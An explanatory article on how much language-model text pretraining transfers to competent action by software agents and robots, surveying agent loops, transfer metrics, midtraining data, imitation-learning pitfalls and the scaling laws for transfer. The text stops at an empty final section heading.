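# How Much Text Pretraining Transfers to Competent Action in Software and Physical Environments

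## Language models as agents: the basic parts and what counts as transfer

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Language models underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers also connect them to command lines, web browsers, desktop computers, games and robots. A model connected this way works as an agent, a system that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions that change them.

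Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, consists of predicting the next token across a very large body of data. Very little of that data records anyone clicking a button or moving an arm. In machine learning, transfer means using what a system learned in one task to perform another, and the question here is how far the skill gained in pretraining transfers to action. If text supplies most of what an agent needs, better text predictors will become better agents with little extra work. Otherwise, the pace of progress will depend on how quickly developers can collect or generate records of action, which is far easier on a command line than in a kitchen.

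### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If the model generates a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Because each round adds to the prompt, a long task can fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query.

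The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout the loop. Any information carried from one step to the next therefore has to be in the prompt or in notes that the harness keeps.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put the same loop in the notation of agent theory. At time $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes every running process. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot of the window in front. Given the instruction $i$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier observations and actions, it draws its next action from a policy $\pi$:

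$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i, h_t)$$

In a language-model agent, the policy consists of the model and the code that turns its text into executable actions. Either can cause a failure, which is one reason the same model scores differently in different harnesses.

### One small task, three interfaces

Suppose a user wants to rename the file draft.txt to report.txt, and the harness gives the model a command line. The model outputs `ls`, the command that lists files, and the harness returns a list that includes draft.txt. The model then outputs `mv draft.txt report.txt`. That command prints nothing when it succeeds, so a careful agent lists the files again before it reports back. Everything in this exchange is text, and the web contains a lot of text like it. *Exercise 0.4*, a page from a course on the command line, explains that `mv` renames a file if the last argument is a new name and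 moves it if the last argument is an existing directory. Training on many such pages exposes a model to both the rule and worked examples of it.

A model can also act through a screen instead of a command line. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents an interface in which the model can call `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type`, `key` and a dozen other operations, which the customer's software carries out. To rename draft.txt, for example, the model calls `screenshot`, receives an image of a file manager, and outputs a left click at coordinates such as [412, 230], counted in pixels from the top left corner of the image. It then presses the rename key, types the new name, presses Return and takes another screenshot. The model could have learned these steps from a manual, but it has to work out the coordinates from the particular screenshot. Going from "the icon of draft.txt" to a point on the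 screen is called grounding, and it was an obstacle until recently. When Anthropic released a model that could do it in October 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not give coordinates on a screenshot, and so could not reliably direct a mouse.

For a robot, the nearest equivalent is moving a cardboard folder from one tray to another. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that puts this task into the same text-in, text-out format. The prompt contains a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to perform the task. The output is a string of eight integers: one to signal that the task is over, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far it opens. Each quantity except the first is divided into 256 steps. After the arm moves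 a few inches, the system repeats the prompt with a new image. The largest version managed one to three such actions a second, and a simple task might take dozens of them (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). The demonstrations used to train the system came from people who steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

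The plan is similar in all three versions, but the share of the work that written knowledge covers shrinks from the first to the last. The interfaces overlap, however, which affects how to read test scores. OSWorld is a widely used test of desktop tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of its 361 tasks need only a command line, and that in another 30% commands and short scripts can replace much of the clicking. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports results for coding agents that attempted the tasks with no specialised mouse control. Codex with the model GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%, and an audit raised these figures to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models scored 78.7% and 78.0% when working from the screen. A high score on a "desktop" test may therefore be due in good part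 to skill with code.

### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower a single quantity, which *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) writes as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where the $x$'s are the tokens of a document. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The usual data are web pages, code repositories, academic papers, books and news. The product is a base model, which continues documents and does not yet reliably follow instructions.

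A vision-language model also takes images as input. Developers typically build one by joining a language model to a network that encodes images, then training the two on images paired with text. *LLaDA-UI* (2026) describes a typical training order for a model meant to operate screens. The model trains first on captioned pictures, then on reading text in images and counting and locating objects, and then on visual reasoning and some agent tasks. Fine-tuning on interfaces follows.

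In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded examples, which for agents are whole sequences of observations and actions. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the objective is the same as in the preceding stage, to maximise the probability of the recorded tokens. Only the data and the purpose differ. The training algorithm processes a log of somebody renaming a file like any other document, except that developers often leave the computer's replies out of the loss so that the model learns to produce only the agent's turns.

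Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of recorded answers. The model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* describes WebRL, a system in which one language model writes tasks for a web browser, the model in training attempts them, and a third provides the reward by judging success or failure. This lets a model learn from its own mistakes, including ones that no demonstrator would have made.

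### Three measures of transfer

Reinforcement learning researchers had to define what it means for earlier training to help long before language models became agents. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five measures, three of which cover most of what people now ask about transfer in language models.

- Zero-shot success is the share of tasks that the model completes with no training on that task. Taylor and Stone's version, the jumpstart, is the improvement in this starting level that transfer brings.
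- Action training saved is the reduction in demonstrations or practice needed to reach a chosen level of success. Expressed as an amount of data, it is the idea behind "effective data transferred", the extra target-task data that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one.
- The final level is the success rate after so much action training that more of it no longer helps.

These can disagree completely. In a hypothetical example, three models learn to fill in forms on a screen. One starts from random weights, and models A and B start from different kinds of pretraining.

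| Model | Success with no action training | Demonstrations needed to reach 60% | Success after ample training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0% | 100,000 | 90% |
| A | 30% | 40,000 | 80% |
| B | 5% | 10,000 | 85% |

A shows the most transfer when measured by zero-shot success, but B shows the most when measured by training saved, with 90,000 demonstrations against A's 60,000. Both kinds of pretraining lowered the final level of performance, which is called negative transfer. These results are consistent with each other. B might fail at first for a minor reason, such as writing its commands in the wrong format, which a few thousand examples would fix. Both might also keep habits from pretraining that further training never fully removes.

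The middle column depends heavily on the 60% threshold. If the threshold were 88%, neither A nor B would ever reach it, and the saving would disappear. Taylor and Stone object to time-to-threshold measures because the threshold is partly arbitrary. They also object that a jumpstart leaves out learning altogether, and that it can be hard to tell whether a learner has reached its final level. They recommend reporting several measures together. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a comparison from one viewpoint may be biased. It treats the starting level as evidence of generalisation and the final level as evidence of mastery, with the threshold measure closer to one or the other depending on how high the threshold is.

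*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which leaves earlier training out of the total, from strong transfer, which includes it. Language models would look absurdly inefficient under the strong definition. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, which is a huge amount of training to save 90,000 demonstrations. The weak definition is usually the sensible one here, since developers pretrain models for chat and coding anyway. It is less sensible when they add material to the corpus specifically to make better agents, which they now do on a large scale.

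### Why text pretraining is hard to isolate

Strictly defined, text pretraining is pretraining on written language and code only. Very few experiments measure its effect alone. Most measure its effect combined with that of other factors, which vary from model to model.

Transfer is hard to identify partly because ordinary text already contains a lot about computers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained for three passes on a corpus of 427.9 billion tokens of code recovered from web pages, along with the surrounding tutorials, documentation and question-and-answer threads. The Mellum2 corpus adds commit messages and task descriptions to its source files. Sager and colleagues note that HTML, the markup used for web pages, matches what language models saw in pretraining, and that some developers of phone agents therefore translate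 the phone's screen description into simplified HTML. An agent that handles a web page well with no action training may be generalising from prose, or it may have seen many web pages in pretraining.

Agent logs are a more recent addition to training data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and that developers of leading coding models now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In their 500-billion-token recipe at NVIDIA, about 41% is proposed code changes with the discussion around them, 20% whole repositories, 20% repeated pretraining data and 10% logs of agents at work. *Let It Flow* (2025) went further, using about 300 billion tokens of behaviour that stronger models had generated in simulated file systems and web shops, so the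 data also reflected some of those models' action training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a gain of more than 6% on a test of agent skills from 340 billion tokens of such midtraining.

Papers also use the term "pretraining" inconsistently. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) uses "pre-training" for a stage that includes recorded interface sessions, tool calls and practice at predicting how a screen will change after an action, even though the model at the start of that stage, Qwen3-VL, was already a finished vision-language model. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) starts from the same model family, calls its comparable stage "midtraining", and justifies it by the scarcity of interface structure in standard corpora. In robotics, *DM0* (2026) pretrains on web pages, documents, driving scenes, robot scenes and screen sessions together. If a robot trained on this mix then learns a task quickly, its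 speed is only weak evidence of transfer from text.

A few studies vary one factor and hold the rest constant. *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022) compared models pretrained on large text corpora with models trained on HTML alone, after fine-tuning both for web navigation. The models pretrained on text corpora did better by more than 34%. The HTML-only models kept up only on sites where matching words was enough, and they often produced commands in an invalid format. This is fairly direct evidence that broad pretraining helps with action, but the paper's explanation is that large corpora teach the general structure of HTML, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of prose from that of markup. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) varied the proportion of code to ordinary language. More code helped on some tasks but could hurt on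 purely linguistic tasks and on factual knowledge.

Singhal and colleagues ran the clearest recent comparison. They midtrained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens that included the agent logs and another copy without the logs, then gave both copies and the original model the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing faults in real software, the original scored 59.7%, the copy trained without logs 60.5%, and the copy trained with logs 63.5%, so most of the gain came from records of action. But the original model's ordinary pretraining had already included a lot of code, and fine-tuning trained all three versions to imitate agents. The experiment therefore measures how much additional software text raises the fine-tuned score of a model that has already seen plenty. It doesn't show how much of the original model's 59.7% came from text.

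## Why predicting text might teach action, and where the argument breaks

Training a model only to predict text could make it better at acting for two reasons. First, people write about what they want, what they do and what happens as a result, so a model that predicts their writing well has to capture something of how people act. Second, predicting billions of words might teach a network to handle sequences of any kind, for instance by finding the earlier item that matters most for the next one. That ability would be as useful for a robot's joint angles as for sentences.

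If transfer comes mostly from what the text says, pretraining should help with tasks that people write about, such as configuring a server, and much less with tasks they rarely describe, such as keeping a one-legged robot upright. If it comes mostly from general-purpose computation that the model learns while predicting text, pretraining should help even with tasks that involve no language.

### Text as a record of people acting

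Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the argument from content by asking how a document comes to exist. A writer has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

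The training data contains only the text, $U$. But the writer's beliefs and aims shape the whole document, so a model that can infer them from the opening lines will predict the rest better. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial versions of these beliefs and aims, which then steer what the models generate.

A toy experiment shows how this could happen. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imagined encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both, contradictions included. The articles had no author labels, and the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent. Yet 31% of the articles the network generated fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple linear classifier identified the author's type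 from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

Full-sized models give similar but messier evidence. The case closest to action is a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas, which used text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Linear classifiers recovered the condition of the objects in a story from the models' internal states with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text only implied. When the researchers edited those states to change a beaker from full to empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Prompts can also shift a model's apparent goals. One test used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Describing the answerer as a careful professor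 raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to under 20%.

The agents in this argument are all writers, and their actions are all utterances. The argument extends easily to a command line, because a shell command is also an utterance. It extends poorly to controlling a hand, because hardly anybody writes down how tightly they gripped a cup. Andreas lists what the models of 2022 lacked for robust autonomous action: the ability to form long-term memories, solve planning problems, and reason about continuous perception and control. Harnesses now supply some of the memory. Andreas expected text to provide a scaffold for more efficient interactive training later, which is a prediction that models will need less action training, not that they will succeed zero-shot.

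Modelling many agents is also different from being one. The toy network could imitate any of the three authors, but the articles it wrote did not express a consistent view. Developers get a consistent agent by training the model further. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions adapted through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a base model into an assistant. The adapted versions were consistently worse at predicting text than their base models, and retraining them on prediction did not fully restore the skill. So even if the ability to act grows out of the ability to predict, improving one does not automatically improve the other.

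### General machinery, tested without language

Testing the machinery explanation required tasks in which content could not help. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, started from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. Lu and colleagues froze those layers and the feedforward layers between them. They trained only the parts that read inputs, write outputs, mark positions and rescale signals, which made up less than 0.1% of the weights. The model could therefore combine information across tokens only through connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

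They tested this frozen network on seven classification tasks, such as recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations, recognising images and sorting proteins by shape. It did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task, scoring 38.4% against 38% on list operations and 12.7% against 9% on proteins. A frozen network with random weights scored 34.3% and 9.3%. Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained on text might be suited to computation in general. None of the seven tasks involved taking actions.

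*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that this result depended on the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. The original study had used a single rate for almost every task. When Rothermel, Li and colleagues re-ran four tasks across a wide range of rates, networks trained in full from random weights beat the frozen pretrained network on all four, with 57.6% accuracy against 46.1% on list operations. Text pretraining still helped somewhat when the whole network was trained. It raised accuracy from 62.0% to 67.8% on images fed in one pixel at a time, helped slightly with handwritten digits, and made no clear difference to the other two tasks.

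Control tasks came next. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed log of attempts and gets no practice of its own. They built on the Decision Transformer, which treats such a log as a sequence to predict:

$$\tau = (\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_N, s_N, a_N)$$

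Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat{R}_t$ is the total reward from that step to the end. To use the trained network, the operator sets $\hat{R}_t$ to a high value, and the network outputs actions like those that accompanied high rewards in the log.

Reid and colleagues pretrained a network of the same size on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it on logs from four Atari games and three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half cheetah". On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the average for the simulated bodies rose from 74.7 to 78.3, and to 80.1 with GPT-2 in place of the small network. Scores also rose in all four Atari games, though they varied widely across the three runs per game.

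The paper's best-known claim is that pretraining made learning 3 to 6 times faster, measured in hours on a graphics processor. On the hopper, the Decision Transformer took 2 hours 47 minutes to converge, and the small Wikipedia model took 36 minutes. Across the three bodies, the published times give a speed-up of 4.2 to 4.6 times for the Wikipedia model and 2.2 to 2.7 times for GPT-2. But the Decision Transformer ran on its original code and the pretrained models ran on Reid and colleagues' own, so part of the difference may come from the software. The comparison also doesn't show that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed, because every model trained on the same logs.

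A transformer pretrained to predict image pixels did badly, averaging 3.7 points. Reid and colleagues took this as a hint that language and behaviour share a sequential structure that an image unrolled into a line of pixels lacks. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, examined the networks' internals to find the cause. After fine-tuning, the text-pretrained network encoded less information about the control data than one trained from scratch, and its weights had barely changed, so its advantage probably came from something it already had from pretraining. When Takagi let the networks see only the current step, the pretrained network scored 83.7 on the hopper and the network trained from scratch scored −0.2. Takagi concluded that language pretraining gives a network a ready-made way of using context.

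This is weak evidence for a general claim. The two networks scored almost the same on the walker and the half cheetah. Takagi also used a single random seed, so the hopper result could be one failed run. Takagi found that the image model's failure might be partly caused by a cap on the size of training updates, which would weaken the contrast between language and images.

A year later, researchers at New York University replaced Wikipedia with noise. In *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they generated sequences from a Markov chain, a process in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chain had 100 symbols and random transition probabilities that had nothing to do with robots. They also tried symbols drawn independently of one another. After the same fine-tuning on 12 locomotion datasets, with 20 seeds each, the average scores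 were:

| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

Training on the Markov chain for 1,000 updates brought the score to 70.5, slightly above the result of 80,000 updates on Wikipedia. Making each symbol depend on the previous five lowered the average to 71.8. The result for independent symbols counts most against Takagi's explanation, because a network can't learn to use context from such a sequence, only that all symbols are equally likely. Synthetic pretraining also helped a different algorithm that uses a plain feedforward network with no attention, raising its average from 78.0 to 84.9.

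The researchers suspect that pretraining of any kind makes the weights easier to fine-tune. Lu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. A random network whose weights had the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's scored 37.4% on list operations, close to GPT-2's 38.4%. It beat an ordinary random network on handwritten digits but did worse on CIFAR-10, another image-recognition task.

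These experiments show that the gains in simulated locomotion can be explained without appealing to language. They leave open whether text teaches a network to process sequences in ways that help with harder tasks, because locomotion requires little of that ability. When Reid and colleagues tripled the history available to their network, from 20 steps to 60, the score went from 67.7 to 67.3. The experiments also show that beating random starting weights is not enough to credit text with a gain. An experiment should also compare text pretraining with pretraining on meaningless data.

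### Household tasks with the words scrambled

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) uses tasks that require more than balance. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, an agent has to find objects and put them where the goal requires, using actions such as grabbing an apple or opening a fridge. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program, then tested it on familiar kinds of goals and on new combinations. For example, training might include goals about plates and goals about fridges, but never the goal of putting a plate inside a fridge.

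They varied the form of the input separately from the starting weights. One version of the network received goals and observations in English, another received them as arbitrary integers, and a third received them in English words under a fixed shuffle of the whole vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became nonsense. After 500 demonstrations, the three versions completed 22.2%, 18.0% and 18.6% of the new combinations, so meaningful words helped a little. After 20,000 demonstrations, that advantage had disappeared, and the versions completed 58.2%, 57.8% and 58.8%.

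The starting weights mattered more, at least for new combinations:

| Version of the network | Familiar goals | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Random weights, same training | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained, main layers frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Pretrained, inputs averaged instead of in sequence | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Pretraining improved performance by 11 points on new combinations and reduced it by about 3 on familiar ones. The much larger improvement in the abstract, 43.6%, comes from comparing the system with simpler kinds of network, so it includes the benefit of using a transformer.

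This study supports the machinery explanation better than any other from this period. Something in GPT-2's weights helped the agent recombine familiar parts, even when the words had lost their meaning. But Li and colleagues did not pretrain a network on random symbols, so their results don't show how many of the 11 points required pretraining on text.

The content of pretraining text helps when the task resembles what people write. In the web navigation study described earlier, models pretrained on large text corpora clearly beat models pretrained on HTML alone. Both groups had plenty of practice at predicting sequences, so a general skill at prediction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 2026 comparison by Singhal and colleagues shows that the benefit of content has limits, since most of the gain on software repairs came from logs of agents at work and very little from additional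 software text.

### When an imitator's own actions count as evidence

Choosing actions by predicting what an expert would do next can go wrong, however much a model learns about people who act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

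The model learns from these records that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize, so it predicts the records perfectly. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, say box 1, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half. The expert's choice of box 1 was evidence that the prize was there, but the model's own choice is not, because it was made without information about the contents.

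In the notation of causal inference, $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that someone imposes from outside, as opposed to one that the model merely observes. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The mistaken and the correct way to update on them are:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

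The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would take this action. This factor must be left out when the action is the agent's own.

In the box example, one look inside ends the confusion. A noisier example from the same paper shows how it can persist. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly careless expert who knows which machine is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator starts by giving each machine a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls machine 3 and wins nothing.

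If the imitator counts its own pull as evidence, the weight for machine 3 is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is the best becomes 0.03 / 0.09, or 33%. If it leaves the pull out, the weights are 0.05 for machine 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, and the probability becomes 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. So the deluded imitator, which counts its own pull, becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, such an imitator pulled machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payouts, although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with the correct rule, the imitator ended up mostly on machine 1.

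A language model's own output enters its context in the same form as text written by anyone else. A coding agent might guess that a fault is in the date parser and write this down as fact. In its training documents, people who wrote such sentences had usually checked. The most likely continuation is therefore what someone who had checked would write next, so the agent may rewrite a parser that had no fault.

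Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible when the agent's later observations reveal the hidden facts, and serious when those observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. An agent that runs a test after each guess is therefore in a much better position than one that reasons at length without making new observations.

Practice can remove the cause of this error. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent take its own action, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what the right action would have been. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, while the history keeps the agent's. Because the agent chose without knowing the hidden fact, its past actions no longer correlate with that fact in the training data, and the network learns not to treat them as evidence about it. Adding more recorded demonstrations generally can't achieve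 this, because a recording doesn't show what would happen after the agent departs from it. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error by treating actions as choices from outside the model of the world, so only their results count as evidence.

### Small errors and unfamiliar states

An imitator can also fail when no facts are hidden from it. Demonstrations cover the situations that a competent person gets into. One wrong action can put the imitator in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

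Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost for a learner with policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost for the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then:

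$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the chance that the learner departs from the expert during the task is at most $T\epsilon$, and a departure can add at most 1 to the cost at each of up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost is at most 0.4 over 20 steps and at most 40 over 200 steps, so making the task ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold.

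The bound describes the worst case, and the problems that reach it are ones where the learner never recovers from a mistake. The total cost can't exceed $T$, so at this error rate the bound gives no information about tasks of 1,000 steps or more. It also applies to a learner judged only in situations the expert encountered, which describes a language model poorly. Web text contains many accounts of people who broke something and then fixed it, and pretraining on those may teach some of the recovery that clean demonstrations omit. The section on long computer tasks covers measurements of how success rates fall with task length.

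If the learner trains on the situations that it gets into itself, the guarantee improves. Let $\epsilon$ now be the disagreement rate in those situations, and suppose that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

For $u = 5$ and the same error rate, 200 steps add at most 1 instead of 40. DAgger, an algorithm from Ross and colleagues, achieves this bound. In each round, the learner attempts the task, the expert labels every situation the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on the new labels and all earlier data. The guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$ and a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally do not have.

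It also depends on $u$ being small, which requires mistakes to be reversible. Clicking the wrong menu adds only a step or two. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again, even if the agent has practiced recovering from mistakes.

Because expert labels are expensive, Li and colleagues also trained a household agent without them. The agent mixed random actions with its own choices, and a program relabelled each failed attempt with whatever goal it had happened to achieve. If the agent put an apple in the fridge instead of on the table, the attempt became a correct demonstration of putting an apple in the fridge. After imitating these relabelled attempts, the agent reached 46.7% on familiar goals and 25.5% on new combinations. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the same main network scored zero on both because it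 almost never earned a reward to learn from. When it started from the practised agent, it reached 53.7% and 27.8%. Reinforcement learning needs some initial competence to build on, and pretraining can often supply it for tasks on a computer.

DAgger and the remedy for self-evidence collect data in almost the same way, but better prediction helps with only one of the two problems they address. Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner that matches the expert's predictions exactly has little to gain from DAgger, since it no longer strays into unfamiliar situations. Larger models and more demonstrations therefore help with compounding errors. But when the expert's actions depend on hidden facts, they don't stop the agent from treating its own actions as evidence. That problem remains until training includes actions the agent chose itself.

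## Transfer measured as training data saved

*Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), introduced the idea of expressing transfer as an amount of data. It measured how much less Python code a model needs if it has first trained on ordinary text. Forecasters of capable agents have since borrowed its formula, although no model in the experiment took actions.

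### From English text to Python

Some models trained on Python from random weights. Others trained before Python on either 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, or an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model size and the amount of Python each varied over about four orders of magnitude, and training continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped falling.

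The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is here the extra Python that a model of the same size would need to reach the pretrained model's loss from scratch. When Python is scarce, it fits a simple formula:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the runs. For transfer from text to Python, $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. For transfer from the mix of text and code, $k = 2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, with the same $\beta$.

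Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. $N^{0.38}$ is about 774 and $D_F^{0.18}$ about 9.7, and multiplying both by $k$ gives 142 million characters. Pretraining on text has therefore multiplied the model's data about 475 times. The same calculation for larger amounts of Python gives:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | $D_T$ after text | Ratio to $D_F$ | $D_T$ after text and code | Ratio to $D_F$ |
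|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,820 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 680 million | 227 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

These values come from a fitted curve. For the 300,000-character case, Hernandez and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1,000 from their measured losses, twice what the formula gives. The fit holds only in what they call the low-data regime, where $D_F$ is at most a tenth of $D(N)$, the amount of Python that would bring a model of size $N$ to 99% of the performance it could reach with unlimited Python. The last row, at 30 million characters, is therefore valid only if $D(N)$ is at least 300 million characters.

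The ratio shrinks because $\alpha$ is much smaller than 1. A hundredfold increase in Python raises $D_T$ only 2.3 times, so the ratio falls by a factor of 44. Pretraining acts roughly like a supply of extra Python that grows slowly as the model trains on more actual Python. This would make sense if most of what a model learns from the first few hundred thousand characters of Python can also be learned from text, such as the English words in comments and variable names, and the model learns what is specific to Python from later characters.

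The benefit of pretraining grows with model size. On a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. In the formula, making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by about 2.4, roughly the same effect as using a hundred times more Python.

Some of the benefit might come from Python hidden in the web text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text. To test whether hidden Python explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added 0.3% Python to the text. If the benefit had come only from an equal amount already there, the effective data should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer. The test supports that conclusion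 but doesn't prove it, because if Python mixed into text is worth more per character than Python alone, about 0.09% hidden Python would produce the same result.

### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining on text hurt small models when Python data was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with one million weights reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pretrained on text. Small pretrained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times $D(N)$. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which they no longer adapt well. This is negative transfer in final performance, and it means that $D_T$ can be less than zero.

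It is unclear how general the effect is. Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on models trained from scratch on language. They tried only a few learning rates for fine-tuning, on larger models with little data, whereas ossification appeared in smaller models with a lot of data. The re-run of the frozen GPT-2 experiments, described in the previous section, showed how much one badly chosen learning rate can distort such a comparison. Hernandez and colleagues accept that better tuning might remove the effect and that large models might not show it.

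*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in November 2025, reports a similar effect in much larger models. Models with one billion weights soon stopped improving as they trained on more robot data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. The company calls this ossification too. But its evidence is a plateau during pretraining, without a comparison to a model trained from scratch on the target task. This shows that the smaller models ran out of capacity, but not that pretraining made them worse.

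### What more pretraining can't remove

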